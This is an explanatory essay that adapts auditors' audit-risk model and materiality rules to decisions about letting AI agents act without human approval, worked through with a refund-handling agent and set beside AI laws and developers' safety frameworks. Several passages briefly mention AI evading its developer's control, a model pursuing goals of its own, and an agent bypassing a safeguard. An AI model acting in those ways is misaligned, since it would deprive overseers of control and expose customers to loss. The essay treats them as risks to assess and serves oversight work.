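# How Much Assurance to Demand Before Giving AI Agents More Autonomy

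## The decision and the audit-risk model

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. A company can require its agent to ask a person before each action. This is safe but slow, so someone eventually proposes letting the agent take some actions without asking. An autonomy grant is a decision to let a named agent take a stated class of actions with less human approval than before.

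Suppose a retailer has an agent that handles refund requests. The agent reads the complaint, looks up the order and proposes an amount, and a clerk approves each payment. The retailer now wants the agent to pay small refunds by itself. Some of those payments will be wrong, as some of the payments the clerk approves surely are. The manager who approves this change has to decide how much evidence about the agent is enough, knowing that no amount of testing will eliminate the risk.

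Financial auditors have worked on a similar problem for decades. They cannot check every transaction in a large company, yet investors rely on their opinion of its accounts. Auditors use the audit-risk model, which splits the chance of a wrong opinion into parts. They judge some of these parts and use those judgments to work out how much testing remains. Applying the model to agents first requires a clear account of what changes when they are given more autonomy.

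### Autonomy and capability

Granting an agent more autonomy does not make it better at its work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice that developers make. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a weak one can have a lot if its task is simple and narrow. To illustrate this, the paper describes the same agent at five levels of autonomy, keeping the model, tools and user's request fixed. Each level is named after the role left to the human, who is the retailer's clerk in this example.

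| Level | Human's role | What the human does | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent acts only on request or after approval | The agent drafts a refund and the clerk approves it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The clerk handles disputed claims and the agent the plain ones |
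| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, without direct control of the work | The agent runs the queue and asks the clerk how to treat worn goods |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off on consequential actions | The agent pays small refunds alone and asks about large ones |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent pays every refund; the clerk can only shut it down |

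The Level 4 name, "approver", can mislead because the agent contacts the approver only when it is stuck or when an action is consequential. An agent that needs approval for everything is at Level 1, so the retailer's proposal is a jump from Level 1 to Level 4 for one class of payments.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) approve of this focus on the human's role but find no procedure in it for weighing what could go wrong. Their own scheme, written for ExxonMobil, rates capability and permission on separate scales. Capability sets only the maximum permission, just as an employee may be fully able to do a job and still need a signature first. The reviewer then asks whether the risk is acceptable at a given permission level and, if not, moves down a level. This risk judgement determines the final level, and Zheng and colleagues rely on the company's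 existing risk questionnaires to make it. They advise other organisations to use or build their own.

The levels have been adopted faster than any method for choosing between them. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to sort a company's own agents by risk, on the principle that more autonomy calls for more rigorous controls. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included only agents at Level 2 or above in its survey of 30 widely used agents. It found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30, and no public information in 135 of 240 safety-related fields. A retailer that builds its refund agent on a commercial platform will therefore probably have to produce most of the evidence itself.

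### What a financial auditor does

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies in the United States. Under its *AS 1000*, management prepares the financial statements and is responsible for them. The auditor, who must be independent of the company, gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether the statements present the company's position fairly "in all material respects". Material roughly means large or serious enough to change the decision of someone relying on the accounts.

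The auditor looks for misstatements. The PCAOB's *AS 2810* describes a misstatement as a difference between the amount, classification, presentation or disclosure a company reports and what it should have reported. Misstatements can come from honest error or fraud.

A line in the accounts can be wrong in more than one way, so auditors break it down into assertions, the claims management makes by publishing it. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* sorts these into five categories. If a retailer reports $2 million of refunds for the year, it asserts that these refunds took place (occurrence), that none are missing (completeness) and that the amounts are right (valuation). It also asserts that any unpaid refunds are its own debts (obligations) and that the figure is under the proper heading (presentation).

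The breakdown matters because a test of one assertion can be useless for another. An auditor who samples the recorded refunds can find refunds that never happened, but not ones that the company failed to record. Similarly, someone who re-checks the refunds an agent paid won't find the customers it wrongly turned away.

To give a favourable opinion, an auditor needs what the profession calls reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB describes as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, justifies accepting some uncertainty by weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the consequences of a wrong decision based on a sample. If that trade-off doesn't justify accepting some uncertainty, the only alternative is to examine all the data.

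### Inherent, control and detection risk

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor expresses an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated financial statements. This definition excludes the opposite mistake, rejecting sound accounts, which further work usually corrects and auditors treat mainly as a matter of efficiency. For agents, audit risk becomes the risk of approving a grant of autonomy that leads to material harm. The model therefore leaves out the time and wages the retailer loses by keeping the clerk in the loop unnecessarily.

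Three things have to go wrong before an auditor approves bad accounts, and each has its own risk.

Inherent risk is the susceptibility of an assertion to a material misstatement before considering the company's controls. A figure that rests on difficult estimates has a higher inherent risk than a count of cash in a till. For the refund agent, inherent risk is the chance that its mistakes would add up to material harm if its decisions went to the bank unchecked.

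Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls will fail to prevent such a misstatement or detect it in time. The refund agent's controls might include a cap on each payment and an automatic match against the order record. The clerk's approval is also a control, and it is the one that the grant removes. The retailer therefore has to judge control risk without the clerk, taking into account that a good record from the months of supervised work is partly due to the clerk.

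Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss a material misstatement. For the agent, the equivalent procedures are the assessor's tests of its actions.

Inherent and control risk belong to the company, and the auditor can only assess them, based on evidence. If the auditor wants to rate control risk below the maximum and rely on the controls, that evidence must include tests of those controls. The auditor can change only detection risk, through the nature, timing and extent of the testing. The higher inherent and control risk are, the lower the auditor must push detection risk. A low detection risk requires more testing because the auditor can accept only a small chance of missing a material misstatement.

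A retailer that assesses its own agent has more freedom than an auditor because it can lower control risk by adding a safeguard, though it must then assess the new system. Using the model with discipline largely means not confusing adding a safeguard with rating the old ones more generously because the deadline is near.

### The formula

In AS 1101 audit risk is simply "a function of" its components. The arithmetic comes from the appendix to the sampling standard, where the PCAOB gives this relationship:

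AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the audit risk that the auditor is willing to accept, IR is inherent risk and CR is control risk. The last two factors, AP and TD, split detection risk by type of test. AP is the risk that analytical procedures and other relevant tests miss the misstatement. An analytical procedure checks whether figures fit together as expected. For example, the retailer could compare each month's refunds with the returned goods that its warehouse logged. TD is the risk that the detailed test, which examines a sample of individual items, also misses the misstatement. Each factor after the first is conditional on the earlier defences having failed.

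An auditor planning a sample wants to know TD, so the formula is turned round:

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

In the standard's example, the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at the maximum, 100%. The controls would stop a material misstatement about half the time, so control risk is 50%. The analytical procedures would miss 30% of the material misstatements that get past the controls. Then TD = 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.50 × 0.30) = 0.33, so the auditor can use a sample that has a one-in-three chance of missing a material misstatement.

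The sample can miss a third of the misstatements that reach it because the earlier checks catch most of them. If a material misstatement arises in each of 100 audits, the controls stop 50. Of the other 50, the analytical procedures find 35 and miss 15. The sample finds 10 of those 15 and misses 5, which is the 5% the auditor set out to accept.

The appendix also has a table of TD values for other judgments about the controls and the analytical procedures, again with an audit risk of 5% and an inherent risk of 100%:

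| Control risk | AP 10% | AP 30% | AP 50% | AP 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | – | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 30% | – | 55% | 33% | 16% |
| 10% | – | – | – | 50% |

A dash marks the combinations where the other factors already bring audit risk down to 5% or less, so the auditor may not need a detailed sample. In the top right-hand corner, the sample alone has to bring the risk down to that level.

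The same table applies to the refund agent. If its safeguards would stop half of all material failures and the comparison with the warehouse log would miss 30% of the rest, the retailer can accept a 33% risk that its sample misses material failures. If nobody has tested the safeguards, control risk is 100% and the allowable risk drops to 16%. Without the warehouse comparison as well, it drops to 5%. The allowable risk falls even though the agent is unchanged, because the retailer has less reason to trust the checks around it.

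These percentages describe the refunds taken together, not single refunds. An inherent risk of 100% means that, without safeguards, the refunds would certainly contain more error than the retailer can tolerate. An agent that gets 97% of refunds right could still have an inherent risk of 100% if the retailer can't tolerate 3% being wrong.

The PCAOB cautions that the model is not a complete mathematical formula because it omits some factors that can affect each individual risk, though some auditors find it useful for planning. The model treats the risks as independent, which critics dispute. It also assumes that nonsampling risk, the risk that a test misleads for some reason other than chance in which items were sampled, is negligible. The PCAOB justifies this assumption by citing the quality controls at audit firms, but a team testing its first AI agent may have nothing comparable.

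Nor should anyone borrow auditing's 5% figure. The PCAOB warns auditors that risk levels from sampling in other fields may not suit auditing, where many interrelated tests support one conclusion. Equally, auditing's risk levels may not suit other fields. The figure has a weak basis even within auditing. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, observed that it had apparently entered the American guidance as an illustration and then become a standard.

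### Where the model came from

The model grew out of statistical sampling, as Prinsloo (2008) recounts in *The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches*. In *Relating statistical sampling to audit objectives*, Elliott and Rogers (1972) treated the audit as a hypothesis test and proposed that an auditor could accept a weaker sample where the company's controls were good or other procedures covered the same ground. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) added a formula for this to its guidance the same year. For a desired overall reliability of 95% and 50% reliance on controls, it required a sample with 90% reliability, which is the 10% entry in today's table. Anderson described inherent risk as a separate factor in 1977 and a Canadian study included it in 1980, but the AICPA's 1981 standard on sampling left it at 100% because it considered the risk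 difficult and potentially costly to quantify. The AICPA's *Audit risk and materiality in conducting an audit* (1983) made it a factor and merged the two kinds of test into a single detection risk. The auditing theorists Mautz and Sharaf had doubted as early as 1961 that mathematical models would prove as useful in auditing as they had elsewhere, and Leslie thought that the 1983 formula would lead auditors to test too little.

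### From accounts to agents

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Higher levels give more confidence that the audit's conclusion is correct. Deciding whether to give an agent more autonomy involves only one agent and one class of actions, so it is closer to a financial auditor's work on a single account. The auditing terms carry over as follows.

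| In a financial audit | For an AI agent | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Account or class of transactions | Class of actions | Small refunds that no clerk approves |
| Assertion | Claim about those actions | Each refund goes to a customer with a valid claim, in the right amount |
| Misstatement | Harmful action | A payment to a fraudster; the refusal of a valid claim |
| Internal control | Safeguard | A payment cap; a match against the order record |
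| Inherent risk | Chance of a material failure before counting any safeguard | Wrong decisions would reach a material total if nothing stopped them |
| Control risk | Chance that the safeguards fail to prevent or catch it in time | The cap and the order match let that total through |
| Detection risk | Chance that the assessor's tests miss it as well | The warehouse comparison and the sample both look clean |
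| Test of controls | Test of a safeguard in operation | Submitting refunds above the cap to see whether the system blocks them |
| Substantive test | Direct test of the agent's actions | Re-examining a sample of the agent's decisions |
| Audit opinion | Autonomy grant | Permission to pay small refunds alone |

The last row fits least well. An auditor only reports an opinion, and investors decide what to do about it. A grant of autonomy is itself the decision to act, and in many companies the manager who signs it will also have commissioned the tests and stand to gain from approval. It helps to distinguish the assessor, who reaches a conclusion about the agent, from the decision-maker, who acts on it, even where one person does both jobs.

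The timing also differs, because an auditor examines a period that has ended and can draw a sample in which every transaction had a chance of selection. A grant covers refunds that have not happened yet, so the retailer can sample only past decisions, made while a clerk was checking them, and has to argue that future decisions will be similar.

A company can also correct a misstatement if its auditor finds it before the accounts are published. But an agent's harmful action has already happened by the time a test finds it, and how much that matters depends on whether anyone can undo it. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes a programmer can roll back, with an agent that sends control commands to a chemical plant. Refunds fall in between, because the retailer may recover a mistaken payment from a regular customer but probably not from a fraudster.

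## Stating what is allowed and which harms are material

The manager deciding about the refund agent will probably start with a claim like "the agent can handle routine refunds by itself". Nobody can test that claim, because it doesn't specify which version of the agent it covers, which refunds count as routine, or how many mistakes would make it false. Two assessors could examine the same records and reach opposite conclusions without either making an error.

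### A claim that can be tested

In this example, the agent handles 100,000 refunds a month averaging $50, or $5 million in total. The proposal is to let it pay refunds of up to $200 on its own, while the clerk continues to handle larger ones. Larger refunds are rare enough that the calculations can treat the whole $5 million as covered by the proposal. To turn the proposal into a testable claim, the retailer has to specify at least five things.

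| Part of the claim | What the retailer writes down |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The model version, instructions and tools in use on March 1, with the payment cap and the order match switched on |
| Actions | Paying refunds on the retailer's own orders, but no store credit or goodwill payments |
| Limits | $200 per refund and one refund per order |
| Period | March 1 to May 31, ending early if the configuration changes |
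| People affected | Customers in the countries where the agent already works under supervision |

Without the limit of one refund per order, the agent could pay a $600 claim in three parts and stay within $200 each time. If the retailer changes the model in April, the evidence it gathered in February is about a different agent.

The claim is then that, from March 1 to May 31, this configuration will make less than $50,000 of wrong payments in each month while paying these refunds without a clerk's approval. A wrong payment is any amount that the retailer's refund policy did not allow. Wrongful refusals need a separate claim.

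Companies that build advanced AI models have the same difficulty when they define dangerous capabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common thresholds that outsiders could check. Its lowest threshold for hacking depends on whether a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It fixes the software that runs the test, the number of trials and the amount of text the model may process, which is 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). The token limit matters because models succeed more often when they can process more text, so a model that fails ten times out of ten at 100 million tokens may succeed with a higher limit.

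They also require the lower end of the completion rate's confidence interval to be above zero, so that the result does not depend on one lucky run. This adds no protection with the type of interval they chose, because a single success in ten trials already puts the lower end at about 0.25%. Another team could still repeat the test and check whether it gets the same result.

That is harder with one of Anthropic's thresholds, which is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission in April 2026 that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold".

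### How auditors set materiality

The $50,000 in the retailer's claim is a materiality judgement. Under the PCAOB's materiality standard, AS 2105, the auditor first sets an amount for the financial statements as a whole. Under the American standard excerpted in INCP's *Clarified auditing standards*, the auditor sets a lower amount for any particular account or class of transactions where smaller errors could influence people who use the financial statements.

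The auditor then sets a tolerable misstatement for each account, which must be below the overall amount because errors in different accounts add up. Suppose $50,000 is material for a company and the auditor uses that full amount as the limit for each of four accounts. Every account could pass with a $40,000 error, for a total error of $160,000.

The retailer likewise treats wrong payments of $50,000 a month as material, but sets the tolerable amount for this test at $25,000, or 0.5% of the money paid. The other $25,000 allows for wrong payments outside the test, such as large refunds that the clerk approves by mistake, and for errors that the people checking the sample miss.

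The tolerable loss of 0.5% of the money refunded translates to a tolerable failure rate of 0.5% of refunds only if every wrong payment is an average-sized refund that the retailer should not have paid at all. In that case, $25,000 is 500 refunds a month. The same sum could also be 125 wrong refunds of $200 or 2,500 overpayments of $10, so an assessor who counts errors without looking at their size can be far off.

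Auditors often start judging whether an error is material by using a percentage, most commonly 5% of income. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes a company that had overstated its net income by 4%. Its managers and auditor called the error immaterial because no item was off by more than 5%. The staff accepted a percentage as a first step but wrote that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, had already declined to set a general formula in 1980 because it believed that only someone with all the facts can judge materiality. The bulletin is staff guidance, not a binding rule, but experts who discussed it around its 25th anniversary saw no need for changes, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to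 Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024).

The bulletin lists circumstances that can make a small error material. Several have close equivalents in the refund example.

| Circumstance in the SEC staff's list | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The error conceals an unlawful transaction | An employee uses the agent to send refunds to a friend |
| It affects compliance with regulations | The agent refuses refunds that consumer law guarantees |
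| It masks a change in a trend | The monthly total is steady, but wrong payments on one product are doubling |
| It increases managers' pay | The agent underpays customers, which raises the profit margin that determines a manager's bonus |
| The item can be measured precisely | The agent refunds the wrong price although the right one is in the order record |

Whether a harm is deliberate also affects whether it is material. The SEC staff warned against assuming that small deliberate misstatements are immaterial, since managers who adjust earnings on purpose presumably expect investors to care. The staff thought investors would also object to a practice of keeping misstatements just below the threshold. The retailer should likewise expect fraudsters to learn about the $200 limit and claim $199. A cluster of such claims deserves attention even if they total a few thousand dollars. So does a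 single $20 refund that the agent paid by bypassing a safeguard, because the next one may be larger.

Managers sometimes use this flexibility in the other direction, arguing that an error well above 5% is immaterial because earnings happened to be low that year. A retailer that wants to avoid such arguments should write its list of exceptions before it sees any test results.

### Two Supreme Court tests

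The legal meaning of "material" comes from American securities cases. *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) concerned what companies must tell shareholders before a vote. The Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. Weaver's *What Makes an Audit Issue "Material"?* points out that AS 2105 quotes this test instead of giving its own definition of materiality.

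The test is whether an error would matter to an investor, whatever the managers who made it think. This approach is useful for the retailer because the manager proposing the grant may consider a few hundred wrongly refused customers negligible, while the customers and the finance director may disagree.

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Shareholders who sold their shares before a merger was announced sued the company, Basic, because it had publicly denied being in merger talks while it was holding them. The Court applied the *TSC* test and added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude. Because a takeover is about the biggest thing that can happen to a small company, talks about one can become material earlier than talks about a lesser deal.

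Suppose the retailer's engineers find a flaw that gives a fraud ring a 1% chance each month of stealing $2 million. The expected loss is $20,000 a month, which is below the tolerable amount. But the Court asked for a balance and did not prescribe multiplying probability by loss, and the possible loss is 40 times what the retailer considers material. Anyone deciding on the grant would want to know about the flaw, so the assessor should report it separately instead of including it in the average, which is an even worse guide to much larger harms.

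### Harm thresholds in AI laws

American state laws on advanced AI put a number on the magnitude of harm but not on its probability. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its text, which is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

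- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property

The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

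New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has essentially the same definition (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026), but it takes effect only on January 1, 2027. An Illinois law with a "virtually identical" definition takes effect the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law will also require yearly audits by an independent third party, which neither of the other two states does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European Union's rules are broader and also cover disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm, according to a comparison of the regimes in the think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

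The words about human oversight bear directly on decisions to grant autonomy, because removing an approval step can leave an action without meaningful oversight. But neither the California nor the New York law defines "meaningful" or specifies how likely a harm must be before the risk is "material".

The retailer can't use any of these figures to choose its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use other developers' models do not count as frontier developers under the New York law. The scale is also wrong, since one billion dollars is 20,000 times the retailer's material amount, and the agent would need more than 16 years to pay out that much in refunds of any kind.

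### Expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to supply the missing probability for misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each way an attack could happen, they calculate:

Expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. They make this calculation once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it, and attribute the difference in harm to AI. They then adjust for how widely the developer releases the model, since a model that only vetted users can reach should do less damage than one open to everybody.

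The same formula works for refunds. If the agent makes 100,000 payments a month and 0.4% of them are wrong by an average of $50, the expected loss is $20,000. The retailer has to decide in advance whether its limits apply to the total loss or only to the increase caused by the change. Suppose the agent and clerk together let through $15,000 of wrong payments a month and the agent alone would let through $30,000. The increase of $15,000 is below the $25,000 limit, but the total is above it. The limits in this example apply to the total, as an auditor's would.

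Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to the world's cybercrime losses. To keep the added losses below $1 billion a year, the developer's safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

These numbers are much less certain than they look. They scale with an estimate of existing cybercrime losses of $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the bottom of that range, the added harm is about $14 billion, so the finding about public access holds despite this uncertainty. But the success rates, attack volumes and effects of restricting access are the researchers' own assumptions, and the model leaves out any help AI gives defenders. For biological weapons, the researchers found too little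 evidence to produce a figure.

The $1 billion benchmark also doesn't match the estimate, because SB 53 applies it to a single incident and the estimate is an annual total. Nearly three quarters of that total comes from common crimes such as phishing, and no single one of these would come near $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the legal figure only as a rough reference. The retailer's limit avoids the problem because both the limit and the losses are monthly totals.

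### What AI developers commit to

Since 2024, leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the twelve met the criterion that a company state its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability.

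Some companies put numbers on severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Neither gave the probability it would accept. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and said it had set no criteria for accepting the risk that a model pursues goals of its own.

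Stelling and colleagues also found no company that had committed to a measurable standard for the safeguards on a released model, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. They scored only the written commitments in each company's framework, so a company may be more careful in practice. Several companies have since revised their frameworks.

Two models from April 2026 show the difference that a written threshold can make. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten trials. OpenAI classified the model as "High" under its framework, which led to extra safeguards and a programme of restricted access. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten trials, but as Anterola and colleagues point out, Anthropic's framework had no threshold for hacking, so the result triggered no requirements. Anthropic restricted the model's release anyway, but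 it had made no commitment to do so that outsiders could hold it to.

SB 53 does little to close this gap. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it lets each developer define its own thresholds. If a developer promises only to prevent "severe" harm, the state has little to enforce.

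## Deciding how sure to be before saying yes

After setting a limit of $50,000 a month, the retailer still has to decide how sure it must be that the agent will stay below it. This is the assurance level, the confidence the assessor needs before giving a favourable conclusion. The retailer should choose it before testing, because afterwards people can pick a level that fits the result. Suppose the plan called for 95% confidence, but the sample supports only 88% and the launch is a week away. Someone will point out that 88% is nearly 90%, which auditors often accept.

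Repeating a failed test similarly weakens the assurance it provides. If an unsafe agent has a 5% chance of passing a test, it has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. An assessor who reports only the successful try has provided much less assurance than the report implies.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assessors outside financial auditing often work under ISAE 3000, an international standard that covers work such as checking a company's sustainability report. It distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assessor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, for example that the reported figures are correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that nothing came to light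 to suggest the figures are materially wrong.

The standard attaches no percentage to either level. It requires only that limited assurance add something meaningful to the reader's confidence.

For the refund agent, limited assurance might mean interviewing the team that runs it, reading summaries of its logs and following up on anything odd. Reasonable assurance would also require re-examining a proper sample of refunds and testing the safeguards. In either case, the assessor could report finding no material problem, so the manager needs to know how thorough the assessment was.

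### What audit firms mean by 95%

Audit firms set numerical confidence levels for their samples. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the national offices of the four largest accounting firms and two other international firms. For tests of controls, four of the five firms that gave figures used confidence levels of 90 to 95%, while the fifth went as low as 60%. For detailed tests of transactions, every firm's highest level was 95% or 96%, but the lowest ranged from 30% to 63% across firms.

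The low figures follow from the audit-risk model. One firm accepted 30% confidence, or a 70% chance of missing a material misstatement, when it had rated inherent and control risk as low and its analytical procedures as effective. It required 95% when the assertion carried significant risks, control risk was high and the analytical procedures were ineffective. A retailer that copies the 95% is using a figure meant for cases where there is little evidence besides the sample.

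Christensen and colleagues also found that most of the firms used identical sampling parameters for public and private clients, even though the risks differ. This suggests that the firms chose the percentages more by convention than by calculating how much harm a wrong opinion would do. Someone deciding whether to give an AI agent more autonomy can directly calculate the harm a wrong decision would do.

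### Weighing the benefit against the loss

Let B be the benefit of a grant if the agent is safe, L the loss if it is unsafe, and p the probability that it is unsafe, given everything the decision-maker knows. Refusing the grant brings neither benefit nor loss. Approving it brings, on average:

(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is above zero only when:

p < B / (B + L)

For a benefit of $1 million, the rule gives these limits:

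| Loss if the agent is unsafe | Highest acceptable probability that it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% |
| $19 million | 5% |
| $99 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | About 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The familiar 5% therefore fits only a grant whose possible loss is 19 times its benefit.

Suppose a safe refund agent would save the retailer $90,000 over the three months of the grant, after deducting the cost of its extra errors, and an unsafe one would cause a net loss of $270,000. The highest acceptable chance that the agent is unsafe is then 90,000 / 360,000, or 25%. A manager who insisted on 5% would be treating the $270,000 loss as if it were about $1.7 million.

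The p in this rule is the probability that an agent is unsafe, meaning that its failure rate is at or above the tolerable rate. A test with 95% confidence passes an unsafe agent no more than 5% of the time, but p after a pass can be higher or lower than 5% because it also depends on how many agents were unsafe to begin with. Suppose that 20 of 100 agents are unsafe, and a test passes 5% of unsafe agents and 90% of safe ones. It passes one unsafe agent and 72 safe ones, so p after a pass is 1 in 73, or 1.4%. If 80 of the 100 were unsafe, the same test would pass four unsafe agents and 18 safe ones, and p would be 18%. Both results are within the refund agent's 25% limit, but only the first would satisfy a 5% limit. In the audit-risk model, the judgements about inherent and control risk provide the corresponding estimate before testing.

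The rule settles whether to approve on the evidence so far, not whether to stop gathering evidence. If the refund agent has a 20% chance of being unsafe before any testing, the rule already favours approval, with an average gain of $18,000. But if the retailer runs the test and approves only after a pass, the average gain rises to about $62,000, because the test stops nearly all the unsafe agents. The test is therefore worth up to $44,000, and a retailer that skipped it because 20% is below the rule's 25% threshold would forgo most of that gain.

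### What the rule assumes

The formula allows only two outcomes and assigns a single loss to the bad one, but real failures vary in size. For instance, the flaw that exposes the retailer to a $2 million theft has about a 3% chance of causing one over three months. The expected loss of about $59,000 offsets most of the $90,000 benefit. With that flaw in place, the acceptable chance of an ordinary $270,000 failure falls from 25% to about 8.5%. Fixing the flaw would strengthen the case for granting autonomy more than a larger sample of refunds would.

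The rule also assumes that the decision-maker can put a price on the loss and survive it. A dollar lost has to matter as much as a dollar gained, which is roughly true when a large retailer loses $270,000 but not when the loss would bankrupt it. Some losses also can't be offset by any benefit.

Bankruptcy can also distort the calculation in the other direction. A company with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, however much harm its agent does to other people. If it enters $50 million as L when the real harm would be $10 billion, its limit for a $1 million benefit is about 2%, roughly 200 times too high. L should therefore include losses to customers and strangers, and B should include their benefits.

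Small probabilities also add up when a company makes many grants of autonomy. If each grant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, a thousand independent grants have a 9.5% chance of at least one. If the company can absorb the loss, the gains from the other grants offset it on average. If it can't, it needs to limit the total risk from all its grants and allot each one only a share, much as auditors set the tolerable misstatement for one account below the amount for the whole company.

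### The cost of refusing

The B in the rule also includes the benefit lost by wrongly refusing a grant, which audit risk leaves out. If the refund agent is safe, each week of delay loses the retailer about $7,000 in savings and makes customers wait longer for their money. A manager who asks for another month of testing gives up about $30,000 of the grant's benefit, and should be able to explain what result would change the decision.

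Refusing to grant more autonomy can also be less safe than it looks. Clerks who have to approve thousands of correct refunds may stop reading them, and users of other agents sometimes turn off approval prompts. The agent then has the autonomy anyway, without anyone having assessed it.

Suppose that after a refusal there is a 30% chance that staff find a way round the approval step. The savings would be the same, but an unsafe agent would lose $600,000 instead of $270,000 because the workaround also bypasses the payment cap and the order match. Refusing is then worth 0.3 × (90,000 − 690,000p) on average, and approving is worth 90,000 − 360,000p. Approving is better whenever p is below 41%, compared with 25% if staff could not work around a refusal.

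Relying on this argument too often would be a mistake, because anyone who wants a grant can predict that people will ignore a refusal. The retailer also has some control over the 30%. It can make the approval screen quicker to use or prevent staff from disabling it, and either change moves the limit back towards 25%.

### Rigour that rises with the consequence

Engineers in several industries decide how rigorous their work must be before they build anything, based on what a failure would do. DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, has five levels. The level determines which objectives the developer must meet, such as checking the code against its requirements. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

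| Software level | Worst effect of a failure on the aircraft | Objectives | Of these, with independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The standard adds most of the extra objectives between Levels D and C. From C to A it adds only nine more, but the number that need independent checking rises from five to 30. So where a failure could destroy the aircraft, the standard mainly reduces reliance on the developer's own checks.

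Unlike DO-178C, IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, translates its levels into failure rates. Its four safety integrity levels depend on how much risk a safety function must remove. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, Level 1 allows failure in fewer than one in ten of the times it is needed, and Level 4 in fewer than one in 10,000.

A company with many agents could sort the permissions it grants in the same way. It would need modest evidence to let an agent pay small refunds. It would need much more to let an agent change suppliers' bank details, even if the agent is equally accurate at both tasks, because one mistake could send a year's payments to a thief.

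### The four AI Assurance Levels

The engineering standards require more rigour when the consequences are more serious. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines its levels by how deeply an outside auditor can look into an AI developer and how much the auditor still has to take on trust.

| Level | Time | Access | Evidence | Still unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; interviews with key staff | Whether practice matches the documents; abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company conceals |
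| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training logs; safety cases; records of incidents and decisions | Repeats of some of the company's own tests; interviews across departments; checks that the tested model is the one in use | Systems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
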